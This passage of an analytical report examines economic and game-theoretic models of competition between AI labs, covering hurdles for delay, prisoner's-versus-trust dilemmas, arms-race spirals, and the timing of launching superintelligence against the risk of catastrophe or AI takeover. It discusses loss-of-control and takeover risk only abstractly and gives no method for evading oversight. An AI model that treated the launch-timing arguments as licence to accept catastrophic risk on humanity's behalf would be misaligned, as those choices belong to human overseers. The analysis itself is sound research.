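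The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early helps a lab win it. If κ is 0, every lab is equally likely to win, and if κ is very large, the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075 per month. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. A lab that loses keeps an ordinary business worth a third of the prize, so with three labs the prize makes up half of everything at stake, a share written as π.

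### The hurdle for one more month of delay

A lab's hurdle is the minimum value another month of delay must have for the lab to accept it. For N racing labs with a monthly discount rate r, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

One of three labs gains 2.75% by arriving a month earlier. It receives its payoff sooner, which is worth r, or 0.25%, and it improves its chance of winning the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, or 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 / 3 = 2.5%. Its extra speed endangers all three labs, but it counts only the danger to itself, which is a third of the total. It therefore slows down only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

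Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this 8.25%. Another 0.50 comes from the hazard externality, which is the danger that a lab's speed creates for others and that the lab ignores. The contest accounts for the remaining 7.5.

Under a common rule, one limit on research that binds every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25%. The rule reflects the danger to all the labs, and delaying them all by a month changes nobody's chance of winning. A lab with no rivals would have the same hurdle, since N − 1 would be zero, so the difference between the hurdles under racing and under the common rule is also the effect of having rivals.

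| | Hurdle | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last two rows describe labs that have almost stopped doing capability research, and it is hard to imagine governments or investors accepting this for more than four years. If the common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, it can lower the probability of catastrophe to 47% at best. Most of the benefit in the table therefore depends on a willingness to wait a very long time.

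### How much of the gap the contest explains

In Gan's model, racing raises the probability of catastrophe to 75%, which is 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12% and closes 91% of that gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

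The order matters because the hazard externality multiplies the contest's effect. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates demands three times as much safety in return for each advantage it gives up, including its better chance of winning the prize. Once labs count all the danger they create, the contest adds 2.5 points to the hurdle instead of 7.5. Neither order is more correct, so the share attributed to the contest can be anywhere from 39% to 91%.

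The contest also explains less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%. The contest explains 69% of this smaller gap if it is taken first and 20% if it is taken second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality explains the larger part.

The model without the contest gives a rough measure of how much racing would matter if nobody thought speed brought an advantage. In the main case, labs with rivals still face a 12% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% under the common rule. In the less dangerous case, the figures are about 10% and 3.8%. Rivalry therefore adds about six percentage points of risk in both cases, because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others.

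### Rivals multiplied by the prize

The contest part of the hurdle, κ(N − 1)π, is a product, so it is zero if a lab has no rivals, if there is no prize, or if arriving early doesn't help to win it. The extra 7.5 points would disappear without rivalry or without the belief in a winner-take-all market, so it is correct to blame either one.

Changing one factor at a time shows the size of each effect, but the effects can't be added together. Halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49%, and halving π does the same because only their product matters. Removing one of the three labs lowers it to 53%. π rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because there is one fewer ordinary business beside the prize, but each remaining lab has only one rival to beat. Gan doesn't report what happens if both κ and the number of labs fall, but the formula gives a hurdle of 2.75%, which corresponds to a 33% chance of catastrophe.

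| | Contest part of the hurdle | Whole hurdle | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 7.5% | 8.25% | 75% |
| Three labs, κ halved | 3.75% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Two labs | 4.5% | 5.0% | 53% |
| Two labs, κ halved | 2.25% | 2.75% | 33% |

Halving κ alone removes 26 points of risk, and removing one lab alone removes 22. Doing both removes 42 points rather than 48, because each change reduces the risk that the other can remove. Attributing 26 points to the belief in an advantage and another 22 to the number of rivals would therefore count 6 points twice.

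In principle, the contest can also disappear while the labs remain and still think the prize is enormous. Gan considers a perfect form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead of the others, and because each lab's research advances everyone's models, each has to take into account all the danger it adds. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases would fall well short of this, since labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

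### One lab's restraint

If rivals make a lab go faster, one lab slowing down might lead the others to slow down too. Gan tests this by holding one of the three labs at the common rule's research share of 0.06%. The other two cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three labs. A milder limit has a similar effect. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

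The two rivals slow a little because the restrained lab is no longer much of a threat to them. Each now has a nearly even chance of winning, so it gains slightly less by going faster, and its hurdle falls from 8.25% to about 7.6%. The restrained lab arrives about four years after the others, and its chance of winning drops from a third to about 1%.

In Gan's main case, a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't change the others' speed, and if the prize were smaller compared with the labs' ordinary business, the others would speed up. The University of Chicago's policy school gives a more hopeful account of another model, by two of its professors and a co-author (UChicago Harris, 2026). In that model, rivals should respond to a credible commitment to slower and safer development by slowing down too. Both models allow one lab's restraint to spread, but Gan's numbers suggest that it spreads weakly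 and that a lab that cares about winning wouldn't keep such a commitment for long.

### Whether another rival makes the race worse

Gan finds that danger rises with the number of labs. The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three, and 10.6% with four. Four labs spend 95% of their computing power on capability research, the most they can, and the probability of catastrophe reaches 81%. Each added lab has its own computing power, so the increase doesn't come from dividing a fixed supply.

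*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the model that UChicago Harris describes, in which firms divide a fixed supply of resources and each splits its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the same supply, a larger part of it goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This is close to Tan's "suicide region".

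Yet an earlier paper by one of the three co-authors, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of developers, finding that two is the most dangerous. In this model, each developer decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger, which helps its owner to win, but if any developer goes past an unknown threshold, everyone is ruined. Suppose that the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and that small differences in strength greatly affect who wins. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 39% with three and 21% with ten. A lone developer takes no risk, because it has nobody to beat.

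The two models give different results because each developer's choices add to the danger in different ways. In both, a small lead raises a developer's chance of winning by less when it has many rivals, because the lead is less likely to be enough to beat them all. This is the main effect in Polborn's model, where a developer that becomes less careful than everyone else bears the full increase in the risk of ruin, however many rivals it has. In Gan's model, each lab's systems produce an equal share of the industry's danger, so the share that a lab takes into account shrinks from a half to a third to a quarter as labs enter. This makes labs more reckless, and that effect outweighs the smaller benefit of a lead.

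Gan also tries an intermediate assumption, under which the danger from each lab's systems stays the same as more labs enter. The contest part of the hurdle then peaks at three labs and falls slightly with a fourth, so adding labs no longer necessarily makes each one faster. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because each new lab adds its own dangerous systems.

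Both assumptions probably hold some truth for AI, and which fits better depends on the source of the danger. If any lab could lose control of its system through its own mistakes, ten labs create more chances of that than two. But if systems beyond a certain ability are uncontrollable whoever builds them, the risk depends on how far the most reckless developer goes.

More rivals could also slow some developers down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. For a firm that delays for this reason, race intensity would be negative.

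### What remains when speed wins nothing

Whether rivals add risk without a contest also depends on the source of the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same pace until each decides to stop for good. Only the more advanced technology creates danger, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

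Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms will progress at least as far as a firm would if its rival never left the starting point, and no further than a firm would if it kept expecting its rival to stop at any moment. In one of their examples, a firm's market share depends on how far ahead it is. If the firms instead split the market evenly whatever they do, the two limits coincide. With the paper's illustrative numbers, both firms then stop after 1.0 units of progress, with a 22% chance of disaster along the way. A moderately strong contest for market share moves the stopping point to between 1.9 and 3.5 units and raises the chance of disaster to between 44% and 78%.

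As in Gan, a contest can multiply the risk in this example. But without the contest, a rival adds no risk, because two firms stop exactly where one firm would have stopped alone. The same is true in Polborn's model, where nobody would have a reason to take a risk if the prize didn't depend on strength. Gan's extra six points come from every lab adding its own danger and counting only part of it.

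Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on firms seeing each other stop. But it still means that the strongest claim for racing as a separate source of risk holds in only some models. That claim is that rivals make each other reckless even when nothing depends on being first. The weaker claim, that rivals make believing in an advantage dangerous, holds in all the models.

### Treating κ and π as beliefs

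In Gan's model, every lab knows the true values of κ and π. To apply the model to beliefs, we have to read κ as how much labs think arriving early matters and π as how large they think the prize is. The paper doesn't make this interpretation, but it seems reasonable because a lab acts on the advantage it expects. On this reading, persuading all three labs that a head start is half as useful as they thought would lower the risk from 75% to 49%.

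Persuading only some developers might achieve much less. In Polborn's model, developers can value winning differently, but they all end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the one that values winning most. If one developer is going to run a risk that threatens everybody, the others gain nothing by being more careful and lose some of their chance to win. If nine out of ten developers came to think the prize was trivial, but still wanted it a little, they would behave as recklessly as before. The result is this stark because the model assumes that only the most reckless developer creates danger and that caution has no other benefits. But it suggests that the average belief in an industry may be a poor guide to how the industry behaves.

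Gan's model has no equivalent of a timeline belief because it begins when the takeoff starts, but the takeoff can be shorter or longer. With κ unchanged, a lab whose takeoff would take 36 months at the standard research share spends 33% of its computing power on research, while one whose takeoff would take 9 months spends 95%. In a short takeoff, each month at a given level of ability is more dangerous, so delay saves less.

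There is little reason to trust the exact numbers. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to the value that makes this their best choice rather than measuring κ. The 7.5 points that the contest adds to the hurdle are what remains after subtracting discounting and the hazard externality from 8.25, so anything else that makes labs hurry would also be counted as part of the contest's contribution.

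Labs might also race because they don't believe the danger is high. The labs in Gan's model know that the chance of catastrophe is 75% and race anyway, which takes a powerful contest to explain. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's policy proposal *How to pace the US frontier*, which expresses high uncertainty and offers it "for the sake of example". But labs that put the chance below about 11.8% would spend more than half their computing power on research even if speed had no effect on who won. An outsider who saw labs spending half their computing power on research therefore couldn't tell whether they badly wanted to be first or weren't very worried, and the two problems would need different remedies.

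The model also fixes the labs' safety effort, so it shows only how competition affects speed, not whether it cuts into testing or security. When Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety effort under a common rule. Gan therefore expects audits like those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, to reduce risk without slowing the race.

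Finally, each of Gan's labs chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so no lab can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Only racing is stable if the danger is low enough, only lasting restraint is stable if it is high enough, and both are stable in between, as in the trust world described by Roussel and colleagues. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to keep, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival can respond.

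## How rivals' moves and mutual fear sustain a race when beliefs stay fixed

The same beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, how much the winner will gain and how dangerous it will be can lead developers either to race or to pause. The strongest argument that racing adds risk of its own is therefore based on how developers respond to each other. People seem to take more risks after a rival has done so, and developers that would all prefer to slow down may race because they don't trust each other.

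### What people do after a rival takes a risk

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players online for an experiment on racing and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

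The winner could lose everything they had earned to a setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% cap, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. A loser kept their smaller earnings however often they had played Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. Players with a 90% cap were no more careful than players with a 60% cap, and people's general appetite for risk, measured earlier by a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played. The researchers then looked for something that did, and found in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the most detailed regressions, the coefficient is about 0.6, which multiplies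 the odds of an Unsafe move by about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a safe move by the opponent would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

The opponent's move hadn't changed what the player stood to gain. The prize was still 100 points, Unsafe still earned 1.4 points more, and the regressions control for who was ahead. The player had only learned something about the opponent. Some players may have expected the opponent to do the same again and tried to keep up, while others may have copied the move or wanted revenge. The data can't separate these motives.

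The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, refers to a weaker finding. In the most detailed regressions, being ahead is associated with safer play when both players have just played Safe, but this is statistically significant in only one of the two versions. After a player's own Unsafe move, the association disappears or reverses. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything.

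The estimate of 0.6 for the opponent's influence is not firm, because it also depends on the method. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the coefficient falls to 0.28, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). This method may understate the effect, because if one player's recklessness makes the other reckless too, the regression may attribute this to the pair instead of to either player's influence.

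The experiment is weaker evidence about AI laboratories than its framing suggests. Every player had a rival, so it can't show how much more risk people take with a rival than without one, which is what race intensity means. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin everyone. The players were strangers who couldn't negotiate, while laboratories have boards, investors and regulators and can talk to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on everything that came before it, so their coefficients show associations rather than causal effects. Their result makes it plausible that laboratories react to each other's risk-taking even when their beliefs about the prize stay fixed, but it doesn't show how strongly.

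Such reactions could keep a race going for a long time. To explain their results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated players who copy their opponent's last move. If both start with Safe, they never take a risk. If both start with Unsafe, they play Unsafe every round, and if they start differently, they take turns playing Unsafe. The outcomes differ only because of the opening moves, since the rules and the prize are the same in all three cases.

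### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time, GPT-5-nano 17% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%.

The models also differed in what seemed to drive their choices. The opponent's last move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the cap on risk for two of the Gemini models. Some models reacted weakly to an opponent's move or to falling behind, and some reacted in the opposite way from people. Other reactions were impossible to estimate because the model nearly always made the same choice.

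The structure of a race doesn't force players to be reckless when a rival is. How they respond depends partly on who they are, so one company might ignore a rival's shortcut that another would copy.

But some of the differences may reflect confusion instead of strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the game after a move only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models, and they limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they used.

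### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. If both men meant what they said, their companies prefer mutual restraint to a race, but the exchange doesn't show whether they could achieve it.

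In a trust dilemma, which game theorists usually call a stag hunt, two rivals could both hold back if each expected the other to, as in the "trust" world of Roussel and colleagues. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it were sure the other would not, so beliefs about the prize and the danger would fully explain the race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, shows how to tell whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Suppose that winning the race with a controllable AI is worth 1 to a developer, losing to a rival's controllable AI is worth −1, and a loss of control by either of them is worth −D. Whoever builds the AI first loses control of it with probability q, and if nobody builds it, the payoff is 0. If its rival holds back, a developer that builds has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − qD. When qD is greater than 1 − q, it prefers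 to hold back too, which makes the game a trust dilemma. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens when q is above 10%. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, q has to be above 50%.

The harm a developer would suffer from losing the race doesn't affect this boundary, because a developer can't lose if its rival has held back. But that harm matters a great deal once the rival might build, because a developer that holds back may then lose.

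The essay treats the rival's choice as known, but its numbers can also be applied to a developer that is unsure. Such a developer should build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above 1 − (1 − q)/(qD). With D = 9, this threshold is 19% for a developer that puts the risk of losing control (q) at 12%, 56% for one that puts it at 20%, and 74% for one that puts it at 30%. All three would prefer a truce, but the first would abandon it on a fairly slight suspicion that its rival will build.

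According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more, so the heads of some leading companies may well see themselves in a trust dilemma. This assumes that they think a catastrophe would be much worse than victory would be good, and that each developer considers its own AI as dangerous as its rival's. In Tan's model, a developer that trusts itself more than its rival has an additional reason to go first.

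### How a few reckless developers can start a race

Doubt can spread even among developers that would nearly all prefer a truce. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, describe two governments that each decide whether to build new weapons. A government that stays unarmed beside an armed neighbour suffers a large loss, d, while one that arms alone makes a small gain, μ. Arming has a cost, c, which differs between governments, and each government knows only its own. If c is less than μ, the government arms whatever its neighbour does. Any other government would prefer that neither side arm, but it arms if it is sufficiently afraid that its neighbour will.

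To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose that one developer in ten races whatever its rival does. Each of the others races once it thinks the chance that its rival is racing exceeds a personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. No developer knows which kind of rival it faces.

Everyone can work out that a rival races with a probability of at least 10%. This exceeds the thresholds of the most nervous eighth of the other developers, so they will race too, and the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125, or about 21%. That exceeds more developers' thresholds, which raises the probability to 34%, then 48%, 64% and 82%. At 82%, even the calmest developer has a reason to race, so everyone does. Nobody has changed their mind about when AGI will arrive, how large the prize is or how dangerous the technology is. A developer can reason through all these steps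 before anyone has acted.

Now suppose the thresholds run from 0.3 to 1 instead. One developer in ten still races regardless, but a 10% chance of meeting one isn't enough to make anyone else race, so the share racing stays at 10%. Even if a scare made everyone believe that 60% of developers were racing, only 49% would want to race. Once they realised this, the figure would fall to 34%, then 15%, then back to 10%.

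Baliga and Sjöström call the rule that separates these cases the multiplier condition. For every possible cost of arming c, the share of governments with a cost of c or less, multiplied by d, must be at least c. If the condition holds, every government arms, because each has enough to fear from governments more inclined to arm than itself. The condition holds if costs are spread evenly and are all smaller than d. It fails if governments with low costs are rare enough, because fear then can't spread from the few that always arm to the many that would rather not.

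When the condition holds, universal arming is the only stable outcome as long as some governments are reckless, however rare they are. Likewise, in the AI example, if one developer in a hundred is reckless instead of one in ten, the reasoning takes more steps but still ends with everyone racing.

The result depends on both governments being very uncertain about each other. If each knows roughly what arming would cost its neighbour, and that this is more than μ, a truce is possible again. A truce is also possible if only one government's preferences are public knowledge, because its neighbour then knows that it isn't reckless, and that government knows its neighbour knows this. AI companies know a good deal about each other because staff move between them and their leaders give frequent interviews. They may therefore be less prone to this kind of spiral than governments that keep more secrets.

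Fear also spreads only if a rival's aggression makes a moderate developer more aggressive. In a later paper, Baliga and Sjöström allow for the opposite case, in which moderates back down. For example, a laboratory might give up because its rival is too far ahead, which would slow the race. The paper also adds a third party, "the extremist", to study how outsiders can manipulate such a conflict.

### Whether talking helps

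Developers who distrust each other are unlikely to fix that just by saying they want to slow down. Every developer wants its rivals to hold back, so even one that plans to race has a reason to sound peaceful. We would expect the remarks by Hassabis and Amodei both from leaders who want a truce and from leaders who want only their rivals to slow down.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that unenforceable talk can still help prevent an arms race. Before choosing whether to arm, each government sends either a friendly message or a hostile one. The most peaceful governments send friendly messages, as do the most aggressive, who hope to catch their neighbour unarmed. Governments in the middle send the hostile messages. They are fairly ready to arm but mainly want to know what their neighbour will do.

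If both messages are hostile, neither side arms, because each has learned that the other isn't one of the governments that always arm. If only one is hostile, both arm. If both are friendly, the peaceful governments stay unarmed and accept a small risk of having been deceived, because the fairly aggressive governments have identified themselves by sending hostile messages. Without that middle group, there is a gap between the few governments that always arm and the many that would rather not, much like the gap in the example with thresholds from 0.3 to 1.

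If aggressive governments are rare enough, talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. But another stable outcome always exists, in which everyone ignores the talk. Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of sincere and insincere friendliness. Winston Churchill sincerely offered Germany a "naval holiday" for 1913, and Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler accepted a limit on his fleet of 35% of Britain's, which he did not intend to respect.

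None of this would help in a prisoner's dilemma, so the value of talks between AI companies or governments depends partly on how dangerous the participants think AI is.

### What developers can see of each other

Developers can also watch each other instead of relying on promises. The earlier result from *Racing to Ruin* assumes that each firm immediately sees the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm learns this only after a delay. A firm that stops now falls behind while its rival carries on, and it remains exposed to disaster until the rival notices and stops too. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, even though this makes disaster certain.

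However, the delay has to be very long to sustain a race. In the paper's numerical example, a continuing race ends in disaster after 1 unit of time on average, and racing forever is stable only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. Even then, the firms can stop if each expects the other to. Slow news alone is therefore a weak explanation for a race between firms that are each sure the other is sensible.

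Doubts about whether a rival is rational do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy" type that will never stop. With the same numbers, and with news taking 2 units on average, their formulas imply that two rational firms race forever if each puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together at once or race forever, and above 17% racing forever is no longer stable. These thresholds are low because safety is so valuable in the example that stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If disaster struck at 60% of the assumed rate, racing forever would remain stable until each firm put the chance that the other is rational at about 38%.

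Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop racing. A firm that will soon find out may prefer to check before stopping itself, and if both firms wait to check, neither stops. When each firm puts the chance that the other is rational at about 8%, they can agree to stop at the same moment only if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. Stopping first and trusting the rival to follow is worthwhile only if the delay is below about 0.6 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if developers hardly trust each other, though a large one would help.

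In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate what a firm loses by slowing down alone. They use "pacing" to mean advancing only as fast as safety research does. In one of their examples, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, measured relative to their initial profits. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had kept racing. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

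The same sensitivity to rivals can also keep firms from racing. In this model, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. At moderate levels of danger, the threat works only if the time between developing a new capability and releasing it is short enough. Secrecy about capabilities, one of the five risky choices, can therefore help cause a race as well as result from one.

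### Is fear of a rival just another belief?

Fear of a rival is itself a belief, but it is a higher-order belief that can change separately from beliefs about timing and advantage. A forecaster could persuade every laboratory that AGI is ten years further off without making any of them trust the others more. A laboratory could also reassure its rivals by letting inspectors in, even if everyone still thought that AGI was two years away and would give its owner a decisive advantage.

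A better objection is that how much a developer fears a rival depends on how much advantage it expects from arriving first. If there were no advantage, it would have nothing to fear from a faster rival except the rival's accidents, and it couldn't prevent those by racing. The less winning and losing matter to a developer, the more certain it needs to be that its rival is racing before it has a reason to race itself. For example, a developer that puts the risk of losing control at 20%, and considers this nine times as bad as winning is good, should build once it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to build. If it came to think that winning and losing mattered half as much, with a catastrophe as bad as before, the threshold would rise to 78%.

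So mutual fear probably couldn't start a dangerous race over a prize that nobody valued. But it can determine whether developers that value the prize end up racing, and it can keep them racing after their beliefs have weakened. Suppose the developers in the earlier example, with thresholds between 0 and 0.8, came to think the prize was smaller, and every threshold rose by 0.1. If this happened before the race began, nobody would follow the reckless tenth, because a 10% chance of facing a racing rival would no longer exceed anyone's threshold. If it happened once everyone was racing, they would all continue, because each would still be sure that its rival was racing and no threshold would be above 0.9. To stop, they would also need a reason to expect the others to stop.

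## Risky choices that need no rival

Even a developer with no competitors might hurry because it wants the benefits of AI soon, thinks the danger is small, or expects delay to create new dangers.

### The price of waiting

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a single decision-maker who chooses how long to use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones concludes that the decision-maker should keep using the AI until v = g/δ, where g is the growth rate, δ is the chance of extinction per year of use, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption per person is around $40,000.

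If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so the decision-maker uses the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economists assume, the decision-maker stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

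If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below 6, so the decision-maker never uses the AI. Jones made up both risk figures, but they show how much a belief about risk can matter without a rival. If two developers had the same values but one put the annual risk at 1% and the other at 2%, the first might run the AI for decades while the second shut it down.

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk when the AI is launched. If extra consumption loses its value quickly, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if the AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, 10% growth would justify a risk of 29%. A developer that expects medical breakthroughs therefore has a much stronger reason to hurry than one that expects only greater wealth.

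Bostrom (2026) bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on life expectancy. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, the launch still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

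That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. If each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, another year at a risk of 19% would lower it by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose an 81% chance of a much longer life, which is also a loss of about 2 points. The best time to launch is therefore when the risk reaches about 19%. A developer that starts at 20% waits eight months, one that starts at 50% waits more than nine years, and one that starts at 5% launches immediately.

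Pessimism about safety research can lead this developer to launch sooner, because waiting would remove little risk. If a year of research removed only 1% of the remaining risk, under Bostrom's assumptions the developer would launch at any risk below about 69%. Bostrom expects research to go fastest once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system, so he often recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment.

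Impatience can delay a launch. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the developer that starts at 20% waits 2.6 years instead of eight months, because most of the extra life lies far in the future while the danger is immediate. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the same developer launches at once.

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which is the main objection to using these results as a guide. He leaves future generations for later work, though extinction would prevent them from ever living. Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, since future generations would live longer too.

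There is little evidence that such reasoning has shortened anyone's tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's argument in his newsletter Import AI (2026), so developers know about it, but this doesn't show that any of them acted on it. In Gan's model, impatience accounts for very little of a racing lab's haste, although the labs in the model care about profits and give no weight to lives saved.

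### Unused computing power

Some people also argue that delay is dangerous because it lets unused computing power build up, which is called a hardware overhang. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. If AI development stopped while chips and algorithms kept improving, restarting it could bring a sudden leap in ability, and society would have had less practice living with weaker systems.

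A developer without rivals would have less reason to worry, because when it restarted it could bring the new chips into use gradually and test at each step. The leap is much harder to avoid if several developers restart together and each fears that the others will use all their chips.

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a version of the argument that depends more explicitly on rivals. Cheaper hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including some too small to afford safety teams, and would make coordination harder. Much of the force of this argument for haste therefore comes from competition, even though it appears to be about the technology.

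### Less time for safety research

A short timeline can increase the danger even if nobody changes their behaviour. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. By that estimate, the risk would be 45% if superintelligence arrived after 5 years and 30% if it arrived after 20. This 15-point difference would exist even with only one developer, so it would be a mistake to blame it on racing unless racing had brought the date forward.

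McAleese acknowledges that these numbers are very uncertain, and the steady decline is also a guess. But the argument depends only on the weaker assumption that more years of research make superintelligence safer.

The argument is also about when superintelligence actually arrives, so a developer that wrongly believes AGI is two years away hasn't lost any research time. The belief might help, since McAleese expects more people to work on alignment as the problem seems more urgent. It could also do harm if it led researchers to abandon slow but promising projects.

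Delaying superintelligence has its own dangers, because an aligned one could protect humanity from other threats. McAleese puts the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from steady threats such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change at about 0.003%, roughly 300 times smaller than the benefit of another year of alignment research. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts their combined risk at about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.1% a year, so on these figures delay is still safer unless a very dangerous technology is about to arrive.

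With McAleese's figures, Bostrom's calculation favors launching immediately instead of waiting. Another year of research would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, but 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose a 50% chance of a much longer life, an expected loss of 1.25 points. Two developers without rivals could therefore agree on all the facts, yet one would launch immediately to save people alive today while the other would wait decades to prevent extinction.

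### Rivals in company policies

Jones, Bostrom and McAleese consider what would be best for humanity, but real companies may take risks for mostly unrelated reasons. Nobody can change a company's rivals while holding its beliefs fixed, but two companies have written down part of what they would do if their competition changed.

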